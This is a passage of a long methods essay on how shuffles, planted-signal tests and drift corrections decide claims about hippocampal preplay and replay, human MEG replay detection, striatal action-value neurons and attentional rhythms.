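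The small number of independent comparisons is a better reason for caution. The experiment with the new arm rested on six cell orders, one for each running direction in each of three mice, but the significance test, which gave a p-value below 10⁻³², counted every burst as a separate trial. If a mouse's hippocampus tends to repeat a few sequences, one chance resemblance between a sequence and the later path would make many bursts significant. Azizi, Wiskott and Cheng (2013), in *A computational model for preplay in the hippocampus*, found such resemblances in a simulated network that stored several maps. Even when they placed the place fields of a new environment at random, some of the network's spontaneous sequences matched the new order because it happened to resemble the order in an old map. The results from four more mice and the later rats make chance resemblance a less likely explanation,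 but counting each burst separately still overstates the evidence.

### The case against it, and positions in between

The main challenge to preplay came in 2015, when experimenters recorded hundreds of place cells at once while rats explored several new tracks. They found many synchronous bursts in the sleep before running, but the order of firing correlated with the rats' paths only in bursts after running. Dragoi and Tonegawa had suggested that earlier studies missed preplay because their samples were too small or their methods too insensitive, so a recording this large was a serious test. Analyzing fewer cells did not reveal preplay either. When the experimenters reduced each recording to 15 cells, the typical correlation in more than 8,000 bursts before running was 0.35, compared with 0.36 in shuffled data.

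The same experimenters gave some rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many rapid changes in their connections. Rats that explored under the drug did not develop the later path-like bursts. This is good evidence that the sequences come from learning during the run, but weaker evidence that no sequence existed beforehand, because the preplay account also allows for learning. *Development of schemas revealed by prior experience and NMDA receptor knock-out* (Dragoi and Tonegawa, 2013) proposes that activity from the preceding sleep provides a framework, which NMDA receptors in one hippocampal region then help to adjust quickly. The absence of any correlation before the run is therefore stronger evidence against preplay than the drug result.

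In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) found preplay of an unexplored arm of a track only after rats had seen the arm, and only if food had been put there. Four rats ran up the stem of a T-shaped track and could see its two arms through a barrier. The experimenters then put food on one arm. While the rats rested afterwards, 7.37 percent of bursts matched the order of the place fields that later appeared on the arm with food, against 4.86 percent in shuffled data. For the other arm, the figures were 4.41 and 4.22 percent. When the rats rested before seeing any of the track, the bursts did not match the food arm significantly more often than chance.

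A reviewer pointed out that this result conflicts with the earlier reports of preplay, in which the mice needed neither a view of the track nor food. These rats had seen the arm and watched the food arrive, so the information behind the match could have come from a cue rather than a stock of sequences. While the food was in view, cells that would later fire on the food arm were already more active than those for the other arm. The preference for the food arm remained after the researchers equalised the firing rates, so the difference in activity alone doesn't explain it. However, the study used only four rats, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

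Takigawa and colleagues returned to the question after calibrating every method to a measured false-positive rate of 5 percent. About 10 percent of the bursts from before running were then significant, which is about what chance gives when each burst is tested against two tracks at 5 percent each. The decoded probabilities also did not favour the track chosen by the sequence test. On both measures, and with all eight methods, preplay was indistinguishable from scrambled data.

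Other researchers think both sides are partly right. Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, divided cells by how they behaved during sleep, exploration and later sleep. A rigid group, mostly fast-firing cells, changed little and carried little information about place. Slow-firing cells became much more specific to places during exploration and participated more in ripples. A sequence that mixes the two groups could have some order before the run and much more afterwards. *Retuning of hippocampal representations during sleep* also attributes the place tuning of cells during sleep to several factors, including structure that existed before the animal saw the maze.

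### One data set, three null distributions

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, tested the same bursts against three of the shuffles. They analysed recordings from four rats on a 1.8-metre track, including 6,749 ripples from the sleep before running. Instead of scoring a finished path, they modelled how the decoded position *z* changes from moment to moment:

d*z* = *λ* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

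The drift *λ* is the speed at which the position moves along the track, and *σ* sets the size of the random jitter d*W*. At any moment the model could switch from this moving state to one in which the position stays still or one in which it jumps at random. The time a ripple spent in the moving state measured how much sequence it contained.

Ripples from waking and from sleep after running contained more sequential activity than any of the three shuffles produced. Ripples from sleep before running exceeded the time-bin shuffle but were no different from data with shuffled cell identities or rotated place fields. Long sequences were also rare. After subtracting what the time-bin shuffle produced, Wu and Wei estimated that 0.64 percent of ripples before running contained more than 100 milliseconds of movement, compared with 4.21 percent in later sleep and 16.07 percent when the rats were awake.

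In the worked example with cells A, B and C, persistent firing alone was enough to pass the time-bin shuffle and fail the identity shuffle. Wu and Wei similarly warn that reordering the slices makes each neuron's firing less smooth than it really is, so the null distribution may be too easy to beat. They also note that some apparent preplay could be replay of similar places the rats already knew. Their data therefore show some temporal structure before the run, but don't link it to the positions of the cells' fields on the later track.

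The choice of shuffle can reverse the direction of an effect. Wu and Wei also measured how often the decoded position stays in one place during a ripple. In 52.8 percent of awake ripples, it did so for more than 50 milliseconds in total. The figure was 43.9 percent with shuffled cell identities, which makes staying in one place seem more common than chance, but 55.7 percent with shuffled time bins, which makes it seem slightly less common. On its own, the 52.8 percent is not good evidence that about half of all ripples represent a single place.

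Wu and Wei suggest that different shuffles may explain why some laboratories find preplay and others do not. This may hold for studies that relied on reordering time slices, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the original experiment shuffled the order of the cells, which breaks the same link as an identity shuffle. The remaining disagreement must have another source, such as the choice of bursts, the animals' earlier experience, or the small number of cell orders.

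### Significant preplay from a network without a map

Even if preplay passed every shuffle in the table, a stored map of the future track would be only one possible explanation. In *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, Breffle, Germaine and colleagues (2024) simulated a hippocampal network that had no such map and could not learn. They placed each excitatory neuron at random in one or more overlapping clusters, and neurons connected to one another only if they shared a cluster. The standard version had 15 clusters, and a neuron belonged to 1.25 of them on average.

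To simulate running, the researchers gave the network inputs that grew steadily stronger towards one end of the track or the other, as the sight of a landmark might. The strength of each input to a neuron was random but depended on the neuron's clusters. These inputs were enough to produce place fields along the whole track. To simulate sleep, the researchers switched off the position inputs and let the network fire spontaneously, which produced bursts of activity. They decoded these bursts using the place fields from the simulated run, and the decoded positions formed paths significantly more often than expected by chance.

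Neurons in the same cluster excite one another, so they tend to fire together during a burst. They also receive similar inputs on the track, so their place fields tend to lie close together. As activity spreads from one cluster to another through shared neurons, the decoded position can move along the track. The bursts and the place fields agree because both depend on the clusters, which the researchers had assigned at random before there was any track. A significant test result would therefore reflect a real relation between the bursts and the place fields, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the bursts represent the path to come.

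A more selective shuffle can show what the match depends on. Preplay disappeared when Breffle and colleagues shuffled cell identities across the whole network, but remained when they exchanged identities only among cells of the same cluster. The match therefore depended on a cell's cluster and not on the cell's own place in a sequence.

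## Checking for missed signals, and for sequences that are not plans

A good shuffle limits false positives, but it doesn't measure how often the test misses a real effect, so a null result may mean only that the test is weak. A shuffle also can't show what function a real effect serves. A rat's hippocampus may produce a real sequence of places just before the rat sets off, but that sequence may be a memory of an old route that has no influence on where the rat goes.

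### Finding sequences in human recordings

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most studies of human replay rely on sensors outside the head. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, is fast enough to follow replay but mixes the signals of many neurons. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans*, describe a regression method for finding sequences in such recordings.

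Participants first look at pictures in random order, and the researchers train a classifier for each picture to recognise it from the sensor readings. The participants then learn an order, such as A, B, C, D, and then rest. Running the classifiers on the resting recording gives a table *X* with a row for each moment and a column for each picture. Each entry measures how much the brain activity at that moment resembles the response to that picture.

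If the brain replays the order, evidence for A at one moment should predict evidence for B a fixed time later. A first regression measures this for every pair of pictures:

*X*(Δ*t*) = *Xβ*, with the solution *β* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*X*(Δ*t*)

*X*(Δ*t*) is the same table shifted by the time lag Δ*t*. The entry of *β* in row A and column B measures how well A predicts B once the regression has accounted for the other pictures. A second regression compares *β* with the order that the participants learned:

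*β* = *z*₁*T*₁ + *z*₂*T*₂ + *z*₃*T*₃ + *z*₄*T*₄ + error

*T*₁ has a 1 for each step of the learned order and a 0 everywhere else, and *T*₂ has the same steps in reverse. *T*₃ accounts for each picture's prediction of itself, and *T*₄, which is 1 everywhere, accounts for the average link between pictures. The weights *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the forward and backward "sequenceness". If the entries for A to B, B to C and C to D are all 0.05, and every other entry for two different pictures is 0.01, then *z*₄ is 0.01, *z*₁ is 0.04 and *z*₂ is zero.

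The researchers repeat both regressions at many lags, because they don't know how fast replay runs. To get a null distribution, they shuffle the picture labels, recompute the scores and keep the highest score across all lags from each shuffle. A real score is significant if it exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. The method adds up evidence for single steps, and A to B may have occurred minutes away from B to C, so even a significant score doesn't show that the brain replayed the whole sequence at once.

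### Planting a signal to see whether the test finds it

Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, used the method on people who had just learned how ten pictures were connected. They recorded eight minutes of rest before the participants saw any of the pictures and eight minutes after the learning. They analysed the 21 of 30 participants whose classifiers identified the picture on display at least 30 percent of the time (chance was 10 percent). These participants had learned the connections well, but the researchers found no significant replay in the rest period afterwards.

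Either the participants had not replayed the pictures or the test had missed the replay. To check whether the test could miss it, Kern and colleagues added artificial replay to resting recordings made before the participants had seen the pictures, when no real replay of them was possible. For each picture, they took the participant's average sensor pattern 210 milliseconds after the picture appeared and subtracted the average for all the other pictures. They added this pattern to the recording at a random moment, and added the pattern for a connected picture 80 milliseconds later. They then repeated the whole analysis with increasing numbers of these pairs.

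The score became significant only at about 80 pairs a minute, more than one per second for the full eight minutes, and passed a stricter threshold only at about 130. Sharp-wave ripples occur roughly 1.5 to 4 times a minute in resting people and 20 to 25 times a minute in rats resting after a task. If people replay at anything like these rates, the test would have missed the replay.

Earlier tests of the method on computer-generated recordings had made it look far more sensitive. When Kern and colleagues planted pairs in such recordings, about 9 a minute were enough for the method to detect them. One reason for the difference is that the artificial patterns were much easier to tell apart than real ones. Another is that real brains have their own rhythms, such as the alpha rhythm at about 10 cycles a second. If the outputs of two classifiers both follow that rhythm slightly out of step, one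 will seem to predict the other at a fixed lag even without any replay.

The figure of 80 depends on the assumptions behind the planted events. A spontaneous memory is probably fainter than the response to a picture on a screen, so the method would probably need more than 80 events a minute. On the other hand, each planted event contained only two pictures, and the method needs fewer events if each is a longer chain. Replay may also come in bursts dense enough to detect in a short, well-chosen window. Nobody knows how closely the sequences that MEG can detect correspond to ripples in the hippocampus.

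Researchers often support a replay score by showing that it correlates with memory performance. Kern and colleagues tested this method by planting up to twice as much replay in the people who remembered least. The correlation was not significant even at 200 events a minute, because participants' replay scores already differed too much. Some participants with no planted replay had higher replay scores than others with 160 planted events a minute.

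The same procedure can check any detector, including a probe on a language model's activations. Researchers start with real data that cannot contain the effect, take the signal from a real measurement where possible, and plant it at strengths that could plausibly occur. They then run the complete analysis many times at each strength, with the same corrections and thresholds as in the real study. The runs with nothing planted give the false-positive rate, and the share of runs that detect the signal at each strength is the test's sensitivity at that strength. Holding back some data also helps. Kern and colleagues tuned their analysis on half of each resting recording, and a strong artefact at a lag of 100 milliseconds appeared only in the other half.

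A null result is stronger evidence against an effect when the test is more sensitive. Suppose a test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent and detects a planted signal of plausible strength in 90 percent of runs. A null result is then 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, times as likely if the effect is absent as if it is present. If the test detects the signal in only 10 percent of runs, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the null result is almost no evidence that the effect is absent.

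### Memory or planning

Even when the test is sensitive, the shuffle is sound and the sequence is real, neuroscientists disagree about what replay does in a waking animal. On the planning account, replay before a choice presents possible routes so the brain can compare them. What a rat replays should then affect what it does next, whether it takes the replayed route or avoids it. On the memory account, replay maintains stored representations of places, which may help with a later decision but need not affect the next one. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, found support for both.

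According to the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021), the idea that hippocampal sequences reflect planning gained support after György Buzsáki reported in 2007 that they tended to run forwards just before a rat set off and backwards at the end of a run. But many experiments used simple, repetitive tasks. If a rat runs up and down the same track all day, it has recently taken the route ahead many times, so a sequence that matches its future route also matches its past ones.

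In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) used a less repetitive task. Four rats searched for chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find chocolate at an unpredictable well, and could then get more at a "home" well, whose location stayed the same all day and changed the next. During the first 19 trials of a day, every trip home started from a different well, so the rat could not repeat a route.

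Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from up to 250 place cells at once and found 2,028 bursts in which the decoded position followed a smooth path. All of them passed both a cell-identity shuffle and a place-field shuffle. When a rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than at any other well. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, including on the first 19 trials. The direction the rat was facing did not explain this match.

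The home well was also the only place where the rat could count on food, so its reward history could be a cue, like the sound of *fright* in the couplet. A rat that often replays rewarding places will seem to be planning whenever it then goes to one of them.

### A maze that separates the past from the next choice

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, built a maze in which these explanations make different predictions. A rat started each trial at a home port, waited 2 to 20 seconds at one of two central ports, and then chose one of eight arms. Only one arm gave food. After 4 to 15 rewards, the food moved to another arm without any signal, and the rat had to search again. As a result, on many trials the arm the rat had just visited, the arm it was about to choose and the arm that used to give food were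 all different.

The four rats replayed the old goal more than any other arm. While they searched for the new goal, about 20 percent of their replays of distant arms before a choice were of the old one, compared with the 12.5 percent expected by chance with eight arms. Only two of the rats replayed the arm they were about to choose more often than chance, and the excess was small. Even after the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it reliably, they still replayed the old one most. This continued through at least two more changes of goal, although the rats' visits to the old goal dropped within a few trials.

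Gillespie and colleagues also checked whether replay affected the choice indirectly. Once rats had found the goal, they replayed the correct arm no less before mistakes than before correct choices, and a statistical model based on replay counts could barely distinguish correct trials from errors. The rats were no more or less likely to visit the old goal after replaying it, so the replay was apparently not a warning either. Loren Frank, who worked on the experiment, told the Simons Foundation that he had expected it to support planning.

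The results also did not fit a simple memory account, in which replay rehearses whatever just happened, because the rats replayed the arm from the previous trial less often than expected by chance. Gillespie and colleagues propose instead that replay maintains memories of places that have often given food or that the animal hasn't visited for a while. Replay of the current goal fits the part about food, since it became consistently more frequent only after the rat had received about five rewards there. Repeated reward could also explain why Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed routes to the home well.

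A bias against recent places could also explain part of their comparison between future and past routes. Suppose a rat arrives at a crossroads from the south and will leave in one of the other three directions. If its replay avoids the south but is otherwise random, it will match the route the rat takes next a third of the time and never match the route it came by. The replay then seems to predict the future even though it contains no information about which of the three directions the rat will choose. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) provide good evidence of such a bias in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*. They found that replay is "governed by self-avoidance" and steers clear of the path the animal has just taken. A future route therefore has to be compared with other routes the animal could take, not only with the past route.

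### Replies from the planning side

Pfeiffer points to trials on which the rat did not go home but the decoded paths still lay close to the route it took. The home well appeared in these paths less than it did before trips home. Neither the home well's reward history nor avoidance of the last route easily explains such a close match. Frank suggests that replay of an older goal may have drawn the rat towards that goal, but calls this a working hypothesis. Pfeiffer concedes that the recordings cannot show whether the replay guided the rat.

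Another result in favour of planning comes from rats that had to alternate between the arms of a two-choice maze. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* reports that once the rats were choosing correctly more than 85 percent of the time, their forward replay just before a choice was more likely to show the correct path than the wrong one. But the correct arm in this task is the one the rat did not visit last time, so a replay bias against recently visited places would favour the same arm.

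Buzsáki accepts that the eight-arm maze favours replay of the past but warns that small changes to an experiment can alter hippocampal activity enormously. Replay may do different things in different tasks, or at different moments in one task. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports such a division in people. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, participants replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. The rats in the eight-arm maze were also well trained and knew every arm, so they may have had little need to work out a route.

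Work since 2024 has not settled the matter. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* found that replay in rats resembles the imagined routes that an artificial agent tries out before it moves. The recordings came from rats in a maze whose layout and home well changed between sessions. Trips to an unpredictable well served as a control, since a rat can't plan a route to a place it doesn't know. In 2026, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reported that hippocampal sequences in the three seconds before movement distinguished the animals' upcoming destinations. This is better evidence that information about the goal is present before the animal moves, but it does not show that the sequences select the goal. The review *Awake replay* (2025) found "only marginal evidence" that replay supports immediate decisions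 in rodents.

A planning account can also become so flexible that no result would count against it. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, one rat twice replayed a route up an arm where it would get a shock, and then took the safe arm. A supporter of planning could call the replay a warning, and would have called it a plan if the rat had taken the shock arm. Researchers need to state their prediction before they look at the choice.

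### What disruption has shown so far

Several experimenters have interfered with ripples. Pfeiffer and Foster cite work in which electrical stimulation during ripples in waking rats impaired working memory, which holds recent events in mind, but spared memory for places that stay the same. We would expect this if rats use replay to plan flexible routes. Gillespie and colleagues reply that the animals in such experiments were still learning the task. A rat that fails to store what it has just learned will also choose badly later, even if it does its planning outside ripples.

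Most of the other disruption results concern memory storage. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* describes one experiment in which longer ripples helped memory and shortened ones harmed it. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, experimenters stimulated four rats' brains whenever a ripple began during rest or sleep after learning, which interfered with their usual fast learning of new associations. Experimenters can also increase replay. *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats* reports that rats learned to produce more ripples while waiting for a reward, and that the content of their replay stayed much the same.

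All these manipulations change how much replay occurs, regardless of what it represents. They can show that ripples matter, but they can't show that replay of a particular arm affects whether the rat goes there, as the planning account holds.

### Replay without a plan or a value

The memory account also needs a mechanism that would produce the patterns that look like planning. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* offers one, a computational model called CMR-replay. The model links each item it experiences, such as a place, to a context, a running blend of recent items in which older ones gradually fade. Rewarding or novel items form stronger links. At rest, one item becomes active and brings back its context, which activates another item, and so on.

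Suppose the model has learned the places A, B, C and D in that order. If it rests at D, the context of D still contains traces of C and B, so C is likely to come next and the sequence runs backwards. If it rests at A, the sequence can only run forwards. The model therefore reproduces the pattern that Buzsáki found at the two ends of a track, without calculating where to go or what a place is worth. It also replays rewarded places more often, and sometimes joins parts of two known routes into a new one.

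The model reproduces the bias towards places that an animal has not visited lately only if it also assumes that recently active items are less likely to start a replay. Mallory and colleagues' result makes this assumption plausible, but the model does not specify how the brain would do this. The simulations match the direction of the experimental findings but were not meant to match their sizes, and they did not include Pfeiffer and Foster's open arena. The model therefore shows that many signs of planning can arise without planning, but it does not rule out that rats plan. Its designers accept that other parts of the brain could sometimes use a replay to make a decision.

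### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The table sets out three experiments on which the accounts disagree.

| Experiment | If replay guides the next choice | If replay only maintains memories |
|---|---|---|
| Choose trials on which the old goal, the last path and the next path all differ | Replay of an arm changes the chance that the animal goes there next | Reward history and time since the last visit predict replay, and the next choice adds nothing |
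| Interrupt replay of one arm just before a choice, and leave other replay alone | The choice on that trial changes | The choice stays the same, but memory for that arm may suffer later |
| Change the reward on a track where the animal has no choice of route | Replay changes little, because there is no decision to improve | Replay of the rewarded place changes anyway |

The prediction in the last row for replay that guides choices comes from a rival model by Mattar and Daw, in which the brain replays whatever would most improve its future decisions. This prediction might not follow from other accounts of planning, so the experiment would test Mattar and Daw's model more than planning in general.

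Trials in which past and future differ can rule out the simplest confusions, and Gillespie and colleagues have shown that a task with such trials is practical. But these trials still yield only correlations. If an animal replayed an arm and then chose it, some earlier process might have selected the arm and caused both the replay and the choice.

Interrupting only the replay of one particular arm would address this directly. As a control, the experimenter would interrupt replay of a different arm equally often, since stimulation may disturb the animal whatever it was replaying. The timing would be difficult because the sequences in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena lasted only about 100 milliseconds on average, and the equipment would have to recognise the arm from the first part of a sequence and stop the rest.

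## Counting independent samples when signals drift

When Kern and colleagues searched for replay in people, brain rhythms could make one classifier seem to predict another. Slow drift causes a similar problem. Suppose two unrelated signals each drift up or down over an hour. They will be strongly correlated, positively if they drift in the same direction and negatively if they drift in opposite directions. The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) describes one of his examples, a correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England.

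### How many samples there really are

A standard significance test treats a thousand measurements as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. But if a signal barely changes from one measurement to the next, each new measurement adds little. The lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a signal and a copy of itself shifted by one step, measures this. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

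*x*(*t*) = *a* · *x*(*t* − 1) + noise

Here *a* is the lag-one autocorrelation, and values *k* steps apart have a correlation of *a*ᵏ. If *a* is 0.9, values ten steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.35.

Take two unrelated series of this kind, with lag-one autocorrelations *a* and *b*. The correlation between them averages zero over many recordings, but it varies more from one recording to the next than the standard test assumes. For a long recording of *n* samples, its variance is about

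(1/*n*) · (1 + 2*ab* + 2(*ab*)² + 2(*ab*)³ + …) = (1/*n*) · (1 + *ab*)/(1 − *ab*)

With independent samples the variance would be about 1/*n*. The recording is therefore worth only this many independent samples:

effective sample size = *n*(1 − *ab*)/(1 + *ab*)

If *n* is 1,000 and *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.19/1.81, or about 105. Under the standard test, which assumes 1,000 independent samples, any correlation beyond ±0.062 is significant at the 5 percent level. With 105 samples, the threshold should be about ±0.19. If the ±0.062 threshold is used instead, about 53 percent of unrelated pairs will appear significantly correlated.

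A longer recording doesn't reduce this rate, because the standard test's limit falls as fast as the chance correlations shrink. Removing the autocorrelation from one of the signals reduces the rate. If *b* is zero, the effective sample size is *n*, however slowly the other signal drifts.

The formula can be wrong if a series does not follow the simple pattern. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) simulated neurons whose underlying activity had a coefficient of 0.8. Because spike counts are noisy, their lag-one autocorrelation was only about 0.19, as in the real neurons. Suppose we compare 1,000 such counts with a series whose lag-one autocorrelation is 0.95. The formula gives about 690 independent samples, but adding up the correlations at every lag gives about 400. The estimates differ because the noise weakens the counts' autocorrelation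 at every lag but doesn't make the underlying activity's contribution fade any sooner.

### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed how large the effect can be in real data. Using public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice, Meijer compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time. About 70 percent of the neurons had a significant correlation. The formula predicts a similar rate, 69 percent, for two series with lag-one autocorrelations of 0.96. When Meijer replaced the prices with random numbers, only 4.9 percent of neurons had a significant correlation.

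| Correction | Neurons still significant |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5 percent (Bitcoin), 68.8 percent (Ethereum) |
| Bonferroni: divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests | 34.7 percent (Bitcoin), 33.9 percent (Ethereum) |
| Shuffle the minutes of the price record | 41.5 percent |
| Compare with 1,000 stretches of price from other times | 5.6 percent |
| Compare with the price shifted earlier or later in the session | 4.2 percent |

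The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests, but it works only if each p-value is valid. The shuffle fails because it destroys the price's slow drift along with its timing, much as the time-bin shuffle in replay research destroys each cell's continued firing. Prices from other times drift like the original prices but are unrelated to the recording, so they give a fair comparison. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the prices, the share of significant neurons fell sharply, which supports drift as the main cause.

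### Comparing whole sessions

Harris's two main remedies count each session, rather than each time point, as one sample. By this standard, two series are correlated only if the relationship would appear consistently across repeats of the experiment.

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives an example in which a mouse sees stimuli on its left or right. One side is more likely for a block of about 100 trials, and then the probabilities change. If the electrode drifts and loses a neuron after 100 trials, just as a left block ends, the neuron's firing will seem to indicate the block.

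The pseudosession method checks this by generating other sessions that the mouse could have had. The researcher measures how well the neuron's firing predicts the real blocks, then uses the program that chose those blocks to generate, say, 1,000 new sequences. Refitting the prediction to each new sequence gives a null distribution. Most of the new sequences also change near trial 100, so the lost neuron's firing will predict many of them about as well as it predicts the real blocks, and the result won't be significant.

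This method works only if the experimenter generated one of the series at random, using a known rule that did not depend on the animal's behaviour. It needs no assumptions about how the neurons drift, and a significant result supports a causal conclusion. If the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier, simply generating new ones is not valid. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes an exact test for that case.

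Experimenters don't choose an animal's running speed or decisions, so Harris proposes session permutation for these variables. The researcher measures how well neural activity predicts behaviour within each session and adds up the scores. They then pair each session's neural activity with behaviour from a randomly chosen session, add up the scores again, and repeat this for many pairings to get the null distribution. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings.

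The sessions must be independent, take place under the same conditions, and be the same length. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* therefore cut its sessions to the length of the shortest. The neurons can differ between sessions, but then the test shows only that the population as a whole carries the information. A significant result may still have another cause. For example, if an animal's performance and the recording quality both decline over several weeks, sessions with poor performance will also have poor recordings.

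With only one session, a researcher can use the linear shift method, which compares the middle of one series with earlier and later stretches of the other. It requires one series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change during the session. In Harris's simulations, the conservative version of the method gave false positives less than 3 percent of the time.

Harris also simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials, unrelated to the animal's behaviour. A standard test found a significant relation in all 1,000 simulations. When Harris held out trials at random, the neurons still improved predictions of behaviour in every simulation, because each held-out trial lay among training trials with nearly the same values. Tokens that share a document raise an equivalent problem. Holding out consecutive trials reduced the share of simulations with an improvement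 to 54 percent for behaviour that switched between blocks and 92 percent for behaviour that changed continuously. Predicting only later trials from earlier ones reduced it to 1 and 61 percent, respectively.

### Action values in the striatum

Drift has also cast doubt on a widely accepted finding about the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward. Many researchers had reported striatal neurons whose firing follows an action value, the reward that an animal expects from a particular action. They usually estimate this value from the animal's choices and rewards:

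*Q*(*t* + 1) = *Q*(*t*) + *α*(*R*(*t*) − *Q*(*t*))

*R*(*t*) is 1 if the animal received a reward and 0 otherwise, and *Q* stays the same on trials when the animal chooses a different action. If the learning rate *α* is 0.1, each update keeps 90 percent of the old value, so the update rule itself makes action values drift.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. The standard analysis classified 42 percent of them as action-value neurons, when about 10 percent were expected by chance. It also classified 42 percent of simulated neurons that really did follow action values as action-value neurons, so it could not distinguish the two groups. When applied to simulated action values and real recordings from unrelated experiments, the analysis classified 36 percent of cells in a monkey's motor cortex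 and 23 percent of cells in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions as well as its own. This test classed neurons whose activity merely drifted as action-value neurons only at the chance rate. In earlier recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons classed as action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 percent. But the test detected only 29 percent of the simulated neurons that really followed action values, and it would have detected fewer at the stricter threshold used for the rats. The result removes much of the evidence for action values in those recordings, but doesn't show that the signals were absent.

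A different experimental design can avoid much of this loss. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a task in which a coloured cue on each trial signalled one of four pairs of reward probabilities, in random order. They compared the neurons' firing late in the session with these probabilities, which did not drift. This test classified 59 percent of the true action-value neurons, and only 8.5 percent of the wandering neurons, as action-value neurons.

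Even with drift removed, this design does not establish what the neurons represent, because an animal could learn which action to favour without calculating the value of either. In simulations of such an animal, some neurons tracked its probability of choosing an action, and the standard analysis misclassified 38 percent of them as action-value neurons.

Shin and colleagues replied by reanalysing recordings from 27 rats. They used session permutation, pseudosessions and two methods based on phase randomisation, which breaks a signal into waves and gives each a random starting point. On simulated neurons unrelated to value, all four methods had false-positive rates near 5 percent. On the real recordings, with pseudosessions and phase randomisation, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area tested except one part of the striatum. With session permutation, they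 found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. Each session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side changed with every block. Action values from different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A neuron that really followed the value of the left side in its own session would also correlate with left-side values from many other sessions, so the correlation with its own session would not stand out.

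Shin and colleagues prefer phase randomisation, but Harris found that it produced many false positives. The method forces a signal to end near where it began, which real drift need not do. They probably disagree because their simulations differed. The autocorrelation of Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons mostly disappeared within about ten trials, whereas Harris's neurons drifted across the session. A reviewer of an earlier version of Shin and colleagues' paper pointed out that the autocorrelation of the real neurons hardly fell over five trials, while in a simulation like theirs it should fall steadily.

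The pseudosessions are also imperfect, because the experimenters did not control the rats' choices and had to simulate those choices with a learning model, which might miss slow changes such as loss of motivation. The best evidence for action values is therefore that some signals remained significant under session permutation, the test that Shin and colleagues considered too strict.

The more recent *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. This tests where the signals come from more directly, but estimated action values still drift, so the experiment needs the same statistical controls.

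### Rhythms in attention

Psychologists have similarly disputed whether attention switches between objects several times a second. In a typical experiment, a flash draws a participant's attention to one of two objects, and a faint target appears on one of them up to about a second later. Researchers plot accuracy against the delay, break the curve into waves of different frequencies, and look for a peak in strength at some frequency. To test the peak, they shuffle the delays among the trials and repeat the analysis.

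In 2022 a critic pointed out that this shuffle destroys all structure in time, including changes that aren't rhythmic, such as a dip in accuracy after the flash or a drift that never repeats. When the critic simulated accuracy as a random walk, a common version of the test detected a rhythm in more than 40 percent of the simulated experiments.

The critic instead fit a first-order autoregressive model to the accuracy curve and used it to generate thousands of artificial curves. These drift like the real curve but have no regular rhythm, so a peak has to exceed what drift alone would produce. In four published data sets, the original researchers had found 11 significant rhythms in 23 tests, but none remained significant under the new null distribution.

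However, the new test rarely detected simulated rhythms in which accuracy varied by less than 20 percentage points, and experimenters commonly report variations of 15 to 20 points. It also had little power to detect rhythms below 4 cycles a second, near the frequencies that interest many of these researchers. The lack of significant results was therefore weak evidence that the rhythms did not exist.

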